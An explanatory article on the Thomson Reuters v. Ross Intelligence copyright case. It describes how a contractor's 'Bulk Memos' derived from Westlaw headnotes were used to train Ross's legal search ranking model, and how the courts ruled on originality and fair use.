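# Ross Intelligence's training data and the LegalEase "Bulk Memos"

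## Why Ross needed legal questions and answers, and why Westlaw refused a licence

Ross Intelligence was a startup that sold lawyers an AI search engine for case law. To train the engine, Ross paid a research contractor, LegalEase Solutions, for about 25,000 memos, each answering a legal question with passages from judicial opinions. The memo writers drew thousands of the questions from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. Thomson Reuters sued Ross for copyright infringement in May 2020.

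On 29 September 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld a Delaware trial judge's ruling against Ross. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*, this was the first US appellate decision on whether AI training can be fair use, the defence that permits some unlicensed copying. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for a three-judge panel in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The ruling covers 2,243 of Westlaw's editorial notes and leaves other parts of the lawsuit open.

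Before it bought the memos, Ross had asked for access to Westlaw itself, and Thomson Reuters had said no.

### What Westlaw adds to the opinions

Nobody owns American judicial opinions, as the Supreme Court settled in *Banks v. Manchester* (1888), so any company may collect them and sell access. Westlaw does this, and also carries statutes, regulations, law journals and treatises. Lawyers employed as editors by West Publishing, a Thomson Reuters subsidiary, add notes and an index to the opinions. Thomson Reuters' *Page Proof Brief for Plaintiffs-Appellees* (2025) calls this editorial content "the heart of Westlaw" because it lets a researcher find the one useful case among a very large number.

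The notes are called headnotes. A headnote is a short statement of one point of law from an opinion. It appears above the opinion on the screen and links to the passage it comes from. The headnotes at issue in the lawsuit are under seal, so the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, made one up as an example. Bibas (2025), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, began with a sentence from a 1991 Supreme Court opinion on what "original" means in copyright law. His headnote drops the sentence's aside about copying from other works and keeps the rule that the author must have created the work independently and that it must have "some minimal degree of creativity".

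West's written guidelines for its editors, as Montgomery-Reeves summarised them, say that a headnote should run to no more than 800 characters where possible and include only the essential facts. It should generally follow the court's own language, but it must also make sense to a reader who does not have the opinion. These last two instructions conflict, and much of the later argument over copyright arose from that conflict. Ross stressed how closely the editors track the judges' words, while Thomson Reuters stressed that the editors decide how many headnotes a case deserves, what each should include, and which passage of the opinion to link it to.

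The index is the Key Number System, a numbered scheme of legal topics under which the editors file headnotes and opinions. Thomson Reuters' *Complaint* (2020) gives an example that runs from the topic "Abandoned and Lost Property" to the heading "Nature and elements" and then to "In general", which has the number 1k1.1 and held 603 cases at the time. A lawyer who finds one useful headnote can click on its number to see other cases on the same point.

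Thomson Reuters registers Westlaw with the US Copyright Office every three months. It claims copyright in the headnotes and the Key Number System, and expressly disclaims anything that federal officers or employees wrote as part of their official duties, including federal judges' opinions. The courts had to decide whether a headnote that closely follows an opinion can be copyrighted.

### A search engine that quoted judges

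Ross came out of a student competition. In 2014 IBM invited the University of Toronto's computer science department to use Watson, its question-answering computer system, to solve a data problem in any industry. ROSS Intelligence's *Redacted Page Proof Brief for Appellant* (2025) names the team as Andrew Arruda, Jimoh Ovbiagele and Pargles Dall'Oglio. They chose legal research and came second.

Montgomery-Reeves described the founders as three computer science students, but Ross described them in *Amended Partial Answer and Defenses and Amended Counterclaims* (2021) as two computer scientists who teamed up with a lawyer. Ross's version is probably more reliable, since the company was better placed to know. In the same pleading, Ross dated the start of the venture to 2014 and the company's founding to 2015, which may reflect the time between building a prototype and incorporating. Ross later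 joined the startup incubator Y Combinator and had raised $8.7 million from investors by October 2017. It also stopped using Watson and built its own system.

A Ross user typed a question in plain English. The software ran a keyword search over about ten million judicial opinions to collect passages that might be relevant, and a machine-learning model ranked those passages by how well they answered the question. The user saw the best ones, in order, as quotations. Unlike the chatbots that most people now think of as AI, Ross's engine wrote no text. According to the transcript of the June 2026 oral argument in the Third Circuit's *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, Ross's lawyer Mark Davies told the judges that this left "no risk of hallucinations", since every answer was a judge's own words.

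Ross bought its judicial opinions from two small suppliers, Casemaker and Fastcase. It began with bankruptcy law and added other fields as it could. It charged less than $100 a month, which it called a tiny fraction of Westlaw's price.

### Why ten million opinions were not enough

Ross used a free, open-source tool for the keyword search, but sorting the results was harder. Suppose a lawyer asks what originality means in copyright law. A keyword search may return a passage that defines the term, another that mentions in passing that a photograph was original, and a third about a court's "original jurisdiction". All three match the search, but only the first answers the question. Ross's lawyers pointed out in their appeal brief that "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" use identical words but mean different things.

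The usual remedy is supervised learning. People prepare a large set of examples, each pairing an input with the correct output. The program predicts the output for an example, compares its prediction with the correct output, and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the error. It repeats this process example by example, many thousands of times. For an engine like Ross's, the input is a question and a candidate passage, and the output is a grade for how well the passage answers the question. If the training works, the program can then grade passages for questions that were not in the examples.

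The training examples have to include bad answers. "You need that wrong answer," Davies told the Third Circuit. If every passage in the training set were a good answer, a program could get a perfect score by calling everything good, without learning to tell good answers from bad ones.

A collection of judicial opinions contains many passages, but no questions and no ratings of how well a passage answers a question. Someone with legal training has to write each question, find the passage that answers it, and pick out others that answer it partly or not at all. Ross wanted tens of thousands of these sets.

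Westlaw already held something close to the first half of that work. A headnote can be turned into a legal question by adding a question mark and adjusting the grammar, and the passage that the editor linked to it is very likely a good answer. The poor answers would still have to come from somewhere else. Ross did not need all of Westlaw for this. Davies said that there were 28 million headnotes and that Ross had trained on 0.08% of them, or roughly 22,000, but could still handle any sort of legal question because the model had learned how legal language works in general.

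Ross needed graded questions and answers, but it could have produced them without Westlaw, from the opinions it already had. Thomson Reuters made this point in its appeal brief, citing Ross's own testimony. At oral argument, Montgomery-Reeves asked Davies whether Ross could have written its own questions from the same opinions, and he agreed that it could have. Using Westlaw saved time and skilled labour, and Thomson Reuters had paid for that labour over several decades.

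### The request and the refusal

All accounts agree that Ross made a request and Thomson Reuters refused it, but they differ on what Ross asked for. Bibas (2023), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH et al v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, wrote that Ross had tried to get a licence to use Westlaw. In his 2025 opinion, he wrote that Ross had asked to license Westlaw's content because it needed a database of legal questions and answers for training. Thomson Reuters wrote in its appeal brief that Ross had asked for a Westlaw subscription. In its 2021 pleading, Ross admitted only that West had denied it "direct access to Westlaw".

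The difference matters a little because a subscription lets a lawyer use Westlaw for ordinary research, while permission to train a rival search engine on the headnotes would have required a different agreement. It is unclear whether Ross ever explicitly proposed one. None of these accounts gives a date or names the person who asked, and the sentences around the refusal are redacted in the public copy of Thomson Reuters' brief. But Bibas's order of events puts the refusal before the deal for the memos.

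According to Thomson Reuters' complaint, West explained its refusal by telling Ross that it does not give competitors access to its products. Ross denied that part of the complaint in its 2021 answer, but it has never hidden that it was a competitor. It ran an advertisement with the line "ROSS or Westlaw?", and when the judges pressed Davies on the point in 2026, he replied, "It's a direct competitor, and that's great."

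In counterclaims filed in 2021, Ross gave a different reason for wanting Westlaw. It called the headnotes "not useful" and the Key Number System "a relic of another time", and said it wanted Westlaw's collection of opinions and statutes, which customers trusted to be complete. Ross alleged that some customers preferred its search engine to Westlaw's but would not switch because they feared missing an old or unpublished case. Ross said it would have paid for the collection, but Thomson Reuters would not sell it apart from Westlaw's search tools. Ross argued that this bundling broke antitrust law. Law360's *AI Co.'s Antitrust Claims Against Thomson Reuters Tossed* (2024) reported that Bibas ruled for Thomson Reuters on the last of Ross's antitrust claims in September 2024.

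Ross may well have wanted both a better collection of opinions to search and better material to train on. Only the wish for training material explains the memos, since by then Ross had opinions from other suppliers.

Thomson Reuters also argued that Ross had acted in bad faith by obtaining Westlaw material indirectly after being refused a licence. Bibas gave this argument no weight in 2023. The Supreme Court had held in 1994 that a person whose use is fair needs no permission, so asking for it and being refused does not count against them.

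### What a Westlaw subscriber may not do

Even a subscription would not have let Ross build its product from Westlaw. The standard agreement, which Thomson Reuters quoted in its complaint, forbids subscribers to sell, distribute, store or transfer Westlaw's products, or any data in them, "in bulk". It separately forbids doing so "in any way that could be used to replace or substitute for" those products, in whole or in part, or as a component of material offered to third parties. The clause joins these bans with "or", so a bulk transfer breaches it even if the recipient does not intend to compete with Westlaw.

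The agreement allows for a lawyer's normal work. A subscriber may keep "insubstantial portions" of Westlaw's content for an active matter, provided they have no independent value outside the subscriber's own work product and do not substitute for anything West sells. It may also occasionally have West send single documents to people involved in a real case. The agreement prohibits copying, downloading or scraping beyond what it expressly allows.

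Thomson Reuters defended these limits as protection for an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars. Ross called the agreement a contract of adhesion, meaning a standard form whose terms the customer cannot negotiate, and objected that it restricts copying even of material that nobody holds a copyright in. The clause does restrict such copying, because "any data" includes the opinions, and a contract can forbid a subscriber from copying what copyright law would allow.

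Westlaw's subscription terms bound LegalEase, which was a subscriber, but not Ross. LegalEase sold legal research and writing to customers and had no search product of its own, which is why, according to Thomson Reuters' complaint, it was able to get a limited Westlaw licence in 2008. Ross admitted in its answer to the complaint that it had worked with LegalEase since October 2015. It is unclear whether Westlaw refused Ross a licence before or after they began working together. Thomson Reuters later accused LegalEase of breaking the subscription terms on Ross's behalf.

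Bibas pointed out in 2023 that breaking those terms is not the same as infringing a copyright. To prove infringement, Thomson Reuters had to show that it owned a valid copyright, that Ross or its contractor had copied the work, and that the copy was substantially similar to the original. The similarity must be in protected expression, which here means the editors' own contribution. A memo question that resembles a headnote only because both repeat a judge's words does not meet that test.

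## How the Bulk Memos were written and used for training

Ross had worked with LegalEase since October 2015, but the deal for the memos probably dates from 2017. LawNext's *ROSS Comes Out Swinging, Vows To Fight Thomson Reuters' Lawsuit* (2020) reports Thomson Reuters' allegation that Ross contracted with LegalEase that year to get access to Westlaw's data. LegalEase brought in a subcontractor, Morae Global, and drafters at both companies wrote what the court papers call the Bulk Memos.

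Ross asked for questions "that a lawyer would ask", as Bibas put it in 2023, with answers quoted directly from judicial opinions. In its appeal brief, Ross said it had expected the LegalEase lawyers to cite cases and use any "reliable" legal database. The two sides dispute whether Ross told LegalEase to use Westlaw.

A Bulk Memo was about two pages long and contained a question, a handful of quotations and a grade for each quotation. A law firm's memo, by contrast, normally argues for a conclusion. Ross printed part of one Bulk Memo in its brief. The question was "Is it necessary to establish a fiduciary relationship for a claim of accounting?" That is, if you want a court to make someone account for money they handled, must you first show that they owed you a special duty of trust?

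### Turning headnotes into questions

The drafters worked from written guides, including one titled "Best Practices Guide for ROSS Intelligence". Thomson Reuters reproduced parts of these guides in its appeal brief. According to the guides, the contractors took topics from the Key Number System, looked up the Key Numbers within each topic, and assigned each Key Number to an employee. The topic names also appeared in the file names of the memos that Ross received.

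The employee opened the Key Number in Westlaw to see a list of cases with their headnotes, then wrote one memo for each unique headnote. One guide gave an example from the topic "Perpetuities", which covers limits on how long an owner can control what happens to property in the future. The heading about which jurisdiction's law applies had 42 cases with headnotes, so the drafters would prepare 42 memos. Another guide used forgery to show how to estimate the number of memos in advance. Forgery had 19 main headings, one of which had 293 headnotes, enough for 293 memos.

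This helped a contractor that had to deliver 25,000 memos. Drafters starting from the opinions would have had to read each one and decide whether it contained a point of law worth asking about. West's editors had already made that decision, and Westlaw displayed the number of results.

The next step was to rewrite the headnote as a question. The headnotes at issue in the lawsuit are under seal, but Thomson Reuters' public brief shows the guide's example. The headnote "Under Nevada law, abandonment of property may be inferred from acts done" becomes "May abandonment of property under Nevada Law be inferred from acts done." The question uses the same twelve words as the headnote, in a different order.

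Yet in the same guide, LegalEase told its drafters not to just copy and paste headnotes into the questions, as Bibas noted in 2025. This instruction is hard to reconcile with the example, because a drafter who followed the example would have kept all of the headnote's wording even without pasting it. The courts later examined, headnote by headnote, how many of the questions stayed that close to Westlaw.

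Bibas's invented example, based on the Supreme Court's definition of originality, works in much the same way. His headnote begins "Originality, for copyright purposes, means" and his question begins "Does originality for copyright purposes mean". The rest of the wording is identical, ending with "some minimal degree of creativity". The Supreme Court's sentence is clearly the source of both, but it begins "Original, as the term is used in copyright" and contains an aside that both the headnote and the question omit. The question therefore looks more like the headnote than the opinion, and Bibas looked for this kind of resemblance in the real memos.

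Questions made this way are a little odd for a lawyer to ask. Someone who wanted to know what originality means would be unlikely to type out the full definition and ask whether it was correct. This may not have mattered much for training, because even an unnatural question can have better and worse answers.

Ross said the LegalEase lawyers used headnotes to save effort on the less important part of the job, which was framing the questions. It quoted testimony that headnotes provided "an easy way" to do this, and argued that the lawyers could then concentrate on finding and ranking the answers.

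### The four labels

Each memo had four to six passages from judicial opinions, and the drafter labelled every passage "great", "good", "topical" or "irrelevant". The table defines each label as Montgomery-Reeves described it and applies the label to Bibas's sample question. The passages in the last column are illustrative and do not come from a real memo.

| Label | Meaning | Illustration for the question on originality |
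|---|---|---|
| Great | Completely responsive | The Supreme Court's sentence defining "original" |
| Good | Mostly responsive | A passage on how little creativity the law requires, with only a brief mention of independent creation |
| Topical | Somewhat responsive | A passage finding one photograph original because of the photographer's choices, with no general definition |
| Irrelevant | Not responsive | A passage about a court's "original jurisdiction" |

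Every memo needed at least one passage of each kind. According to Ross, a memo had up to four great or good passages, one topical passage and one irrelevant passage. Across 25,000 memos, that makes 100,000 to 150,000 labelled passages, about 50,000 of them topical or irrelevant.

The lawsuit is mostly about the questions, but training a ranking program also requires labels. The program has to learn which passages belong above others, and it can't learn that from a question alone. Patently-O's *Headnote Wars in the AI Space* (2025) described the questions drawn from headnotes as labelled examples, but the drafters put the labels on the passages.

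Montgomery-Reeves wrote that when a drafter started from a headnote, the great passage was "[m]ost frequently" the one that West's editors had linked to that headnote. The training pair could therefore carry over both the editors' choice of a point of law and their decision about where in the opinion the court made it.

The match was valuable even though the passage contained none of West's own words. Ross wanted its search engine to match questions to passages, and each "great" passage taken from a Westlaw link gave the program an example of a match that an editor had already made.

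In its brief, Thomson Reuters argued that copyright protects this pairing as part of Westlaw's "selection and arrangement", separately from the wording of the headnotes. Ross maintained that the dispute was only about individual headnotes.

The link supplied only one of the four to six passages, so someone still had to find the others and grade them all. Ross stressed that the rankings reflected the LegalEase lawyer's own opinion, and argued that the ranked answers mattered as much to the training as the questions did. This seems right as a description of how a ranking program learns, but it does not show that the rest of the memo was independent of Westlaw, because the Key Number page where a drafter found the headnote also listed other cases on the same point. It is unclear how often drafters took their "good" and "topical" passages from that list.

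### The bot

In his 2023 opinion, Bibas wrote, as background, that LegalEase created the memos "both manually and, for a time, with the help of ...". Such a bot automatically opens web pages and saves their text. Bibas did not say when LegalEase used the bot or how many memos it helped to produce.

According to LawNext's report on the complaint, Thomson Reuters said it had investigated a sharp rise in LegalEase's use of Westlaw and found a bot going through the database systematically, downloading and storing content in bulk. In its appeal brief, the company said Ross's contractors had copied about 17,000 annotated cases word for word to obtain the headnotes they used, and hundreds of thousands of annotated cases over the whole project.

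These figures come from one party to the lawsuit, and they do not count memos. To use one headnote, a contractor might save the entire case, including the opinion, the editors' other headnotes and their Key Numbers. The contractors could therefore have copied far more of Westlaw than reached Ross in the memos. Bibas left for trial a separate contract claim, which includes the question of whether Ross bears any responsibility for the bot.

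### What Ross paid

Ross said in its brief that it paid LegalEase $1,000,000 for 25,000 questions and their answers, about 50,000 pages. In 2023, Bibas gave the price as "over a million dollars". That is $40 or a little more per memo, or roughly $7 to $10 per labelled passage.

Ross called this a sizeable investment for a startup, and it was more than a tenth of the $8.7 million that the company had raised by October 2017. But $40 is not much for a legal research memo that required a question, a passage that answered it, at least three other passages, and the judgement to grade them. A lawyer who researched each memo from scratch could easily spend hours on it, while converting a headnote and following its link might take a few minutes. The price does not prove that LegalEase took this shortcut every time, but it helps explain why the shortcut was attractive.

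Thomson Reuters later argued that because a startup like Ross would spend a million dollars on legal questions and answers for training, there was a market for such material, and that Ross had damaged Thomson Reuters' chance to sell into it.

### From memos to a ranking program

Ross had to copy the memos before it could use them for training. Bibas recounted in 2023 that Ross kept copies on its servers, copied the content into a machine-learning "portal", sent another copy to a different server and made more on employees' computers. It then copied parts into another document to process and label them. Under copyright law, each of these steps makes a new copy, so each could infringe if the memos contained protected expression from Westlaw, even though any software company might handle its data this way.

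The software could not process ordinary prose, so Ross turned the memos into numbers. Ross first removed very common words such as "is", "to" and "of". It called this step tokenizing, although programmers normally use that term for splitting a text into words and treat the removal of common ones as a separate step. Ross then reduced each remaining word to its dictionary form, so that "swam" and "swimming" both became "swim". After these steps, Bibas's nineteen-word example question would look something like "originality copyright purpose mean work independently create minimal degree creativity".

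A program that Ross called the "Featurizer" then calculated 27 measurements, or features, from the text. These described the question, the passage and the relationship between them. A simple feature might record how many of the question's words also appear in the passage. Others were meant to capture grammar, meaning and context, which a keyword search misses.

By the end of this stage, each passage was a row of 27 numerical measurements and a label from 0 to 3 for one of the four grades. If Ross processed all 25,000 memos, it would have had between 100,000 and 150,000 rows, or roughly three to four million measurements.

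Ross used the rows to train LambdaMART, an open-source ranking program. LambdaMART scores each passage by running its numbers through a long series of small decision trees. One tree might test whether the word overlap is above a certain level and then raise or lower the score slightly. During training, the program compares passages that belong to the same question. If a good passage scores higher than a great one, the program adds trees that push the two scores towards the right order. It makes the strongest corrections where a mistake would most affect the top of the list.

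The program therefore learns from the ranking of the passages within each memo. A memo with one great, one good, one topical and one irrelevant passage provides six pairs to rank, while a memo with four great passages would provide none because they all have the same grade.

Ross also said that its search engine used neural language models, which belong to the same broad family as the models behind today's chatbots. Ross's language models may have supplied some of the 27 features, but LambdaMART itself is not a neural network.

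At a court hearing, Ross's lawyer said twice that 80% of the memos had gone into the first round of training and the other 20% into validation afterwards. He also said that the company had discarded some memos, which caused some confusion about how many it had used. With 25,000 memos, the split would be about 20,000 for training and 5,000 for validation. In validation, developers check whether the program still ranks passages correctly on examples it did not learn from. A program that does well only on its training examples may have learned their quirks and would be of little use to a lawyer with a new question.

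In 2025, Bibas accepted the lawyer's statement, counted both groups, and concluded that Ross had used "practically 100%" of the memos to train its AI. In its appeal brief, Ross said the engine could also learn from its users' queries, so the memos would have become less important over time. Thomson Reuters later said in its own brief that there was no evidence Ross had trained on anything else.

### The topic list and the 500 opinions

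LegalEase also sent Ross two sets of material that came more directly from Westlaw. One was a list of 91 legal topics from the Key Number System. Bibas wrote in 2023 that Ross admitted it had "considered" the list when drawing up its own 38 topics for an experiment called the "Classifier Project". A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories. In legal search, it might label a question as being about bankruptcy so that the search starts with bankruptcy cases. Ross eventually abandoned the project.

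On appeal, Ross said that it had never copied the Key Number System and that its model's training features came solely from the memos. This would keep the 91 topics out of the search engine, but it does not fully settle the matter, because the drafters had also used West's topics to organise the memos and name the files. In 2025, Bibas found that the parties still disagreed about whether and how Ross had used the Key Number System, and he left that question for a jury.

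The other delivery was a set of 500 judicial opinions with Westlaw's headnotes, Key Numbers and other annotations still attached. Ross said that it did nothing with them. Resemblance is hard to dispute here, because nobody had rewritten the headnotes as questions. The dispute is about what Ross did with the files, and Bibas left this open too, because it was still unclear how Ross had accessed them and how much it had used.

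## Whether the memos copied Westlaw, and Ross's claims of independence

Ross said from the start that it had built its search engine without taking Westlaw's content. When Thomson Reuters sued in May 2020, Ross released an engineer's email and the statement of work for the memos to support its account. It said it had asked LegalEase only for quotations from raw judicial opinions, that it wanted no third-party material, and that its training process could not take in headnotes. In its 2021 pleading, Ross admitted that LegalEase had sent it "excerpts from judicial opinions" and denied using the contractor to access Westlaw.

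By 2023, Ross's account had changed a little. According to Bibas that year, Ross accepted that the headnotes had "influence[d]" the questions but said that lawyers had drafted the questions instead of copying them.

Ross's claims of independence hold up best for the answers in the memos, since every answer was a passage written by a judge. They are weaker for the questions, because a lawyer who rewrites someone else's sentence can still be copying it. The claim about the training process may be true in a narrow sense, because the ranking program needed a question with labelled passages and could not have used a bare headnote. But a headnote rewritten as a question fits that format.

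Ross also argued that any infringement was innocent. That defence can reduce damages but does not remove liability. Bibas held in 2025 that Ross could not use it, because Westlaw's headnotes carry a copyright notice.

### Why this was not a clean room

Under copyright law, two people can independently write the same thing without either infringing. Bibas explained in 2023 that the questions would not infringe if Ross's side had created them independently, however similar they were to the headnotes.

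Companies that expect to have to prove they created a product independently sometimes use a clean room. One team studies the protected product and describes its functions but not how its makers expressed them. Another team, which has never seen the product, builds a new one from the description. If the two products look alike, the company can show that the builders had no access to the original.

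Ross had some distance from Westlaw because LegalEase stood between its engineers and the headnotes, so the engineers did not see most of Westlaw's content. But the LegalEase drafters both read the headnotes and wrote the questions, following a guide that showed them how to turn one into the other, and Westlaw's wording still ended up in the memos. A clean room would have needed a second group of drafters, with no access to Westlaw, to work from the opinions, of which Ross already had about ten million.

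Some of Ross's staff also tried to get into Westlaw. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's account of the appeal ruling, reports that the Third Circuit described three episodes in a footnote. Ross tried to use the login of a law firm that had invested in it, after being told that this broke Westlaw's terms. One employee asked about an account while posing as a solo practitioner, and another used a student account while hiding that he worked for a competitor. These episodes don't prove that anything from those accounts reached the memos, but they make it less plausible that Ross wanted nothing to do with Westlaw.

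### The expert's scores

The best evidence of copying came from Ross's own expert, Barbara Frederiksen-Cross. Bibas described her method in 2023. She paired each of the roughly 25,000 memo questions with the most similar Westlaw headnote, then paired that headnote with the most similar passage in the judicial opinion. She scored both pairs for similarity on a scale of one to five.

The headnote-to-opinion score shows whether a question might resemble a headnote only because both repeat the judge's wording. If the question is close to the headnote but the headnote is not close to the opinion, the drafter probably got the wording from the headnote.

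Frederiksen-Cross put 3,384 headnotes in this last category. The parties disagreed about whether valid registrations still covered 554 of them. Thomson Reuters relied on the other 2,830 and called her scores an admission by Ross. But the scores do not settle the legal question, because they do not show how much of the similarity came from the editors' own contribution.

Thomson Reuters also had direct evidence, since LegalEase admitted copying at least portions of the headnotes. Nobody disputed that LegalEase had access to Westlaw. This was enough for Bibas to rule in 2023 that some copying had taken place. He still had to decide whether the questions were substantially similar to the headnotes, and for this he split the 2,830 into three groups.

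He set aside 1,623 headnotes because Thomson Reuters had not listed them when he ordered it to identify exactly what Ross had copied. Naming the memos and the cases they drew on was not precise enough.

He left another 1,019 for a jury to decide. For these, Ross offered evidence that the opinion either matched the headnote word for word or was closer to the memo question than the headnote was. This put Ross in the awkward position of disputing its own expert's scores, but Bibas thought a reasonable jury could agree with either side.

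Ross's only specific answer on the remaining 188 was that they were a tiny fraction of Westlaw. Bibas held that the 188 were substantially similar to the questions, but he did not find infringement, because a jury still had to decide whether the headnotes were original enough to protect.

### How 2,830 became 2,243

The trial was due to start in August 2024. While preparing for it, Bibas decided that his 2023 ruling "had not gone far enough". He postponed the trial, invited new briefs, and compared the questions, headnotes and opinions himself, one by one.

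He also let the 1,623 headnotes back in. Ross had filed its expert's report on the same day that Thomson Reuters filed its list, so Thomson Reuters could not have used the report to draw up the list. Since Ross's own expert had analysed these headnotes, they could hardly have surprised Ross.

Judges usually leave substantial similarity to a jury, which decides how the works would strike an ordinary user. Bibas reasoned that as a lawyer and judge he was an ordinary user of headnotes. He ruled only where he thought the answer was obvious, which in practice meant that the headnote's language very closely tracked that of the memo question but not that of the opinion. He found 2,243 headnotes that met this test and left the rest for trial. He was not confident enough to rule for Ross on any headnote.

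If all 2,243 headnotes came from the batch of 2,830, as Montgomery-Reeves understood it, Bibas must have changed his mind about at least 432 of the 1,019 he had sent to a jury in 2023, because the other two groups in the batch contain only 1,811. His opinion is not entirely clear on whether they all came from that batch, because he also wrote that he had examined all 3,384.

| Headnotes | What the number counts | Outcome in 2025 |
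|---|---|---|
| 21,787 | Every headnote that Thomson Reuters accused Ross of infringing | Bibas refused to clear Ross on any of them |
| 5,367 | Headnotes that Ross left off a list of near-verbatim quotations from opinions | For trial |
| 3,384 | Headnotes that Ross's expert scored as close to a question but not to the opinion | Bibas read them all |
| 2,830 | The same group without the 554 whose registrations were in dispute | Thomson Reuters asked for judgment on these |
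| 2,243 | Headnotes whose copying Bibas considered obvious | Infringed, unless the copyright has expired |

Bibas's treatment of the 5,367 headnotes shows how strict he was about the comparison. He had ordered Ross to list the headnotes that quoted opinions verbatim or nearly so, and Ross had left these 5,367 off. Thomson Reuters said that Ross had therefore conceded they were protectable. Bibas replied that the omission might show that the headnotes differed from the opinions, but not that the memo questions had copied the headnotes.

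The 2,243 headnotes are about a tenth of those in dispute, but the finding does not show that Ross wrote the rest independently. More than 13,000 were in neither of the batches on which Thomson Reuters sought judgment, and a jury has yet to consider them, so the true number could be much higher. It could also be slightly lower, because a jury must still decide whether some of the copyrights had expired. The finding does not cover the Key Number System or the 500 annotated opinions.

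Montgomery-Reeves noted that Ross, for purposes of the appeal, did not challenge the finding that LegalEase and Morae Global had copied Westlaw headnotes. *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, a litigation tracker from ChatGPT Is Eating the World, reproduces the summary that Ross's lawyer filed in May 2026. The summary refers to "ROSS's internal use of Westlaw's headnotes in memos", which is much more than an admission that the memos used excerpts from opinions. Ross's case now depended on showing that nobody could own the headnotes, or that using them was fair.

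### Whether a headnote is original

In 2023 Bibas thought that a headnote's protection depended on how far its wording departed from the opinion, so one that merely copied the judge would have none. By 2025 he saw the editor as a kind of sculptor, who makes something new by choosing which parts of a block of marble to cut away. He wrote that even a headnote that quotes an opinion verbatim is original, because the editor chose those words from the whole. Originality requires only a "creative spark" under Supreme Court precedent.

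Bibas's comparison of a headnote editor to a sculptor is the weakest part of his opinion. A sculptor decides on a shape that was not in the marble, while an editor who copies a sentence from a judicial opinion finds it already written. Choosing which sentences to copy may well be creative across a collection of headnotes, but it is harder to see what the editor has added to any one of them. Bibas did not have to rely on the comparison, because he did not grant Thomson Reuters judgment on verbatim headnotes.

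The Third Circuit ruled more narrowly, according to Brinsa, holding that the 2,243 headnotes were original because someone had to decide which points of law mattered and how to express them. It did not decide whether a verbatim headnote would be original, since none of the 2,243 was verbatim. The parties had also asked about the Key Number System, but the court did not address it because Ross never argued the point in its briefs.

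Ross's other argument relied on the merger doctrine. Under that doctrine, copyright does not protect the expression of an idea that can be expressed in only a few ways, because owning the expression would amount to owning the idea. Bibas rejected the argument in one sentence, saying that there are many ways to express a point of law.

Authors Alliance, a group that supports authors who want their work to reach a wide audience, thinks he was wrong. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2025), it argued that someone willing to do "some verbal acrobatics" can phrase almost anything in many ways. It said only the reasonable and natural ways should count, and that legal language has few of them because lawyers depend on precise terms. After the appeal, it published *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), using the subtitle to accuse the court of getting merger wrong and doing "a disservice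 to fair use".

This is a good objection to protecting headnotes in general. A lawyer stating the test for originality has little choice but to use the words "independently created" and "creativity". The objection is less persuasive for these 2,243 headnotes, which Bibas picked because their wording did not closely follow the opinion. The judge and the editor each stated the point differently, and the drafter used the editor's version. But two versions do not show that there were "many" ways to state it, and the headnotes are under seal, so outsiders cannot check how large the differences were.

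A middle position is that headnotes have some protection, but very little. Practice Source's *ROSS is Boss Says Amicus Filing* reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the Third Circuit that any copyright in them was "extraordinarily thin". Before the 2025 ruling, Ross argued to Bibas that only a virtually identical copy could infringe such a copyright. Bibas did not adopt that test, but he accepted that the less protectable expression a work has, the closer a copy must be to infringe.

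### The intermediate copying defence

Ross also raised fair use, a separate defence that did not depend on how the drafters had written the questions. The headnotes had gone into the memos, which Ross converted into numbers and used to train its search engine. The engine showed users only judicial opinions, without the headnotes. Ross called this use of the headnotes intermediate copying and relied on two video game cases.

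In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), the games company Accolade copied Sega's software to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console. In *Sony v. Connectix* (2000), Connectix copied Sony's software while building a program that let people play PlayStation games on a computer. The courts held both uses fair, even though Connectix's program competed with Sony's console.

In 2023 Bibas found the comparison plausible. He wrote that the copying was transformative, meaning that it served a new purpose, if Ross's program had only studied language patterns in the headnotes to learn how to find quotations from opinions. It was not transformative if Ross had used the headnotes to get its program to replicate the editors' creative drafting. He left this question and the rest of the fair-use defence to a jury.

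It was difficult to ask a jury whether Ross's program reproduced the Westlaw editors' writing or only studied language patterns, because neither description quite fits. The program could not draft anything, so it did not reproduce the editors' writing. But it learned from more than language patterns, since many of the memos paired a question with the same passage that an editor had linked to the corresponding headnote.

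Two years later Bibas decided the fair use defence himself, and the Third Circuit agreed with the result but not with all of his reasoning. The table shows which side each factor favoured.

| Fair-use factor | Bibas, 2023 | Bibas, 2025 | Third Circuit, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | For a jury | Thomson Reuters | Thomson Reuters |
| Nature of the work | Leaned to Ross, for a jury | Ross | Ross, slightly |
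| Amount taken | Leaned to Ross, for a jury | Ross | Thomson Reuters |
| Effect on the market | For a jury | Thomson Reuters | Thomson Reuters |

### Why Bibas changed his mind

When Bibas considered the purpose of Ross's copying in 2025, he gave two reasons for setting the video game cases aside. First, those cases concerned computer code, which mostly serves a function, while headnotes are prose. Second, the companies in those cases had to copy the software to reach the unprotected ideas inside it. Ross did not need to copy the headnotes, because the law in a headnote is also in the opinion, which anyone can read.

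Necessity is the better of the two reasons because it matters whether the copier had another way to get at the ideas. Whether a text is code or prose does not explain why copying it should be fair.

Without those cases, Bibas turned to the Supreme Court's 2023 decision on Andy Warhol's portraits of Prince, a decision he had declined to "overread" in his earlier opinion. Under it, a commercial use with much the same purpose as the original will probably count against fair use unless there is some other justification. Ross had used the headnotes to build a legal research tool that competed with Westlaw, also a legal research tool.

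The nature of the work favoured Ross because headnotes take some creativity, but less than a novel or a painting. The amount taken also favoured Ross, since its users never received a headnote. Bibas was not persuaded by the argument that Ross had used only a small percentage of Westlaw, because the Supreme Court had once found that 300 words from President Ford's memoirs were too much.

The effect on the market decided the case. In 2023 Bibas wondered whether Ross's product might be different enough from Westlaw not to replace it, and whether Thomson Reuters would ever sell headnotes as training data. In 2025 he held that Ross had meant to create a substitute and that harm to a potential market for AI training data was enough. He held that it did not matter whether Thomson Reuters had ever used that market, and that Ross had to show either that no such market existed or that it would not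 be harmed.

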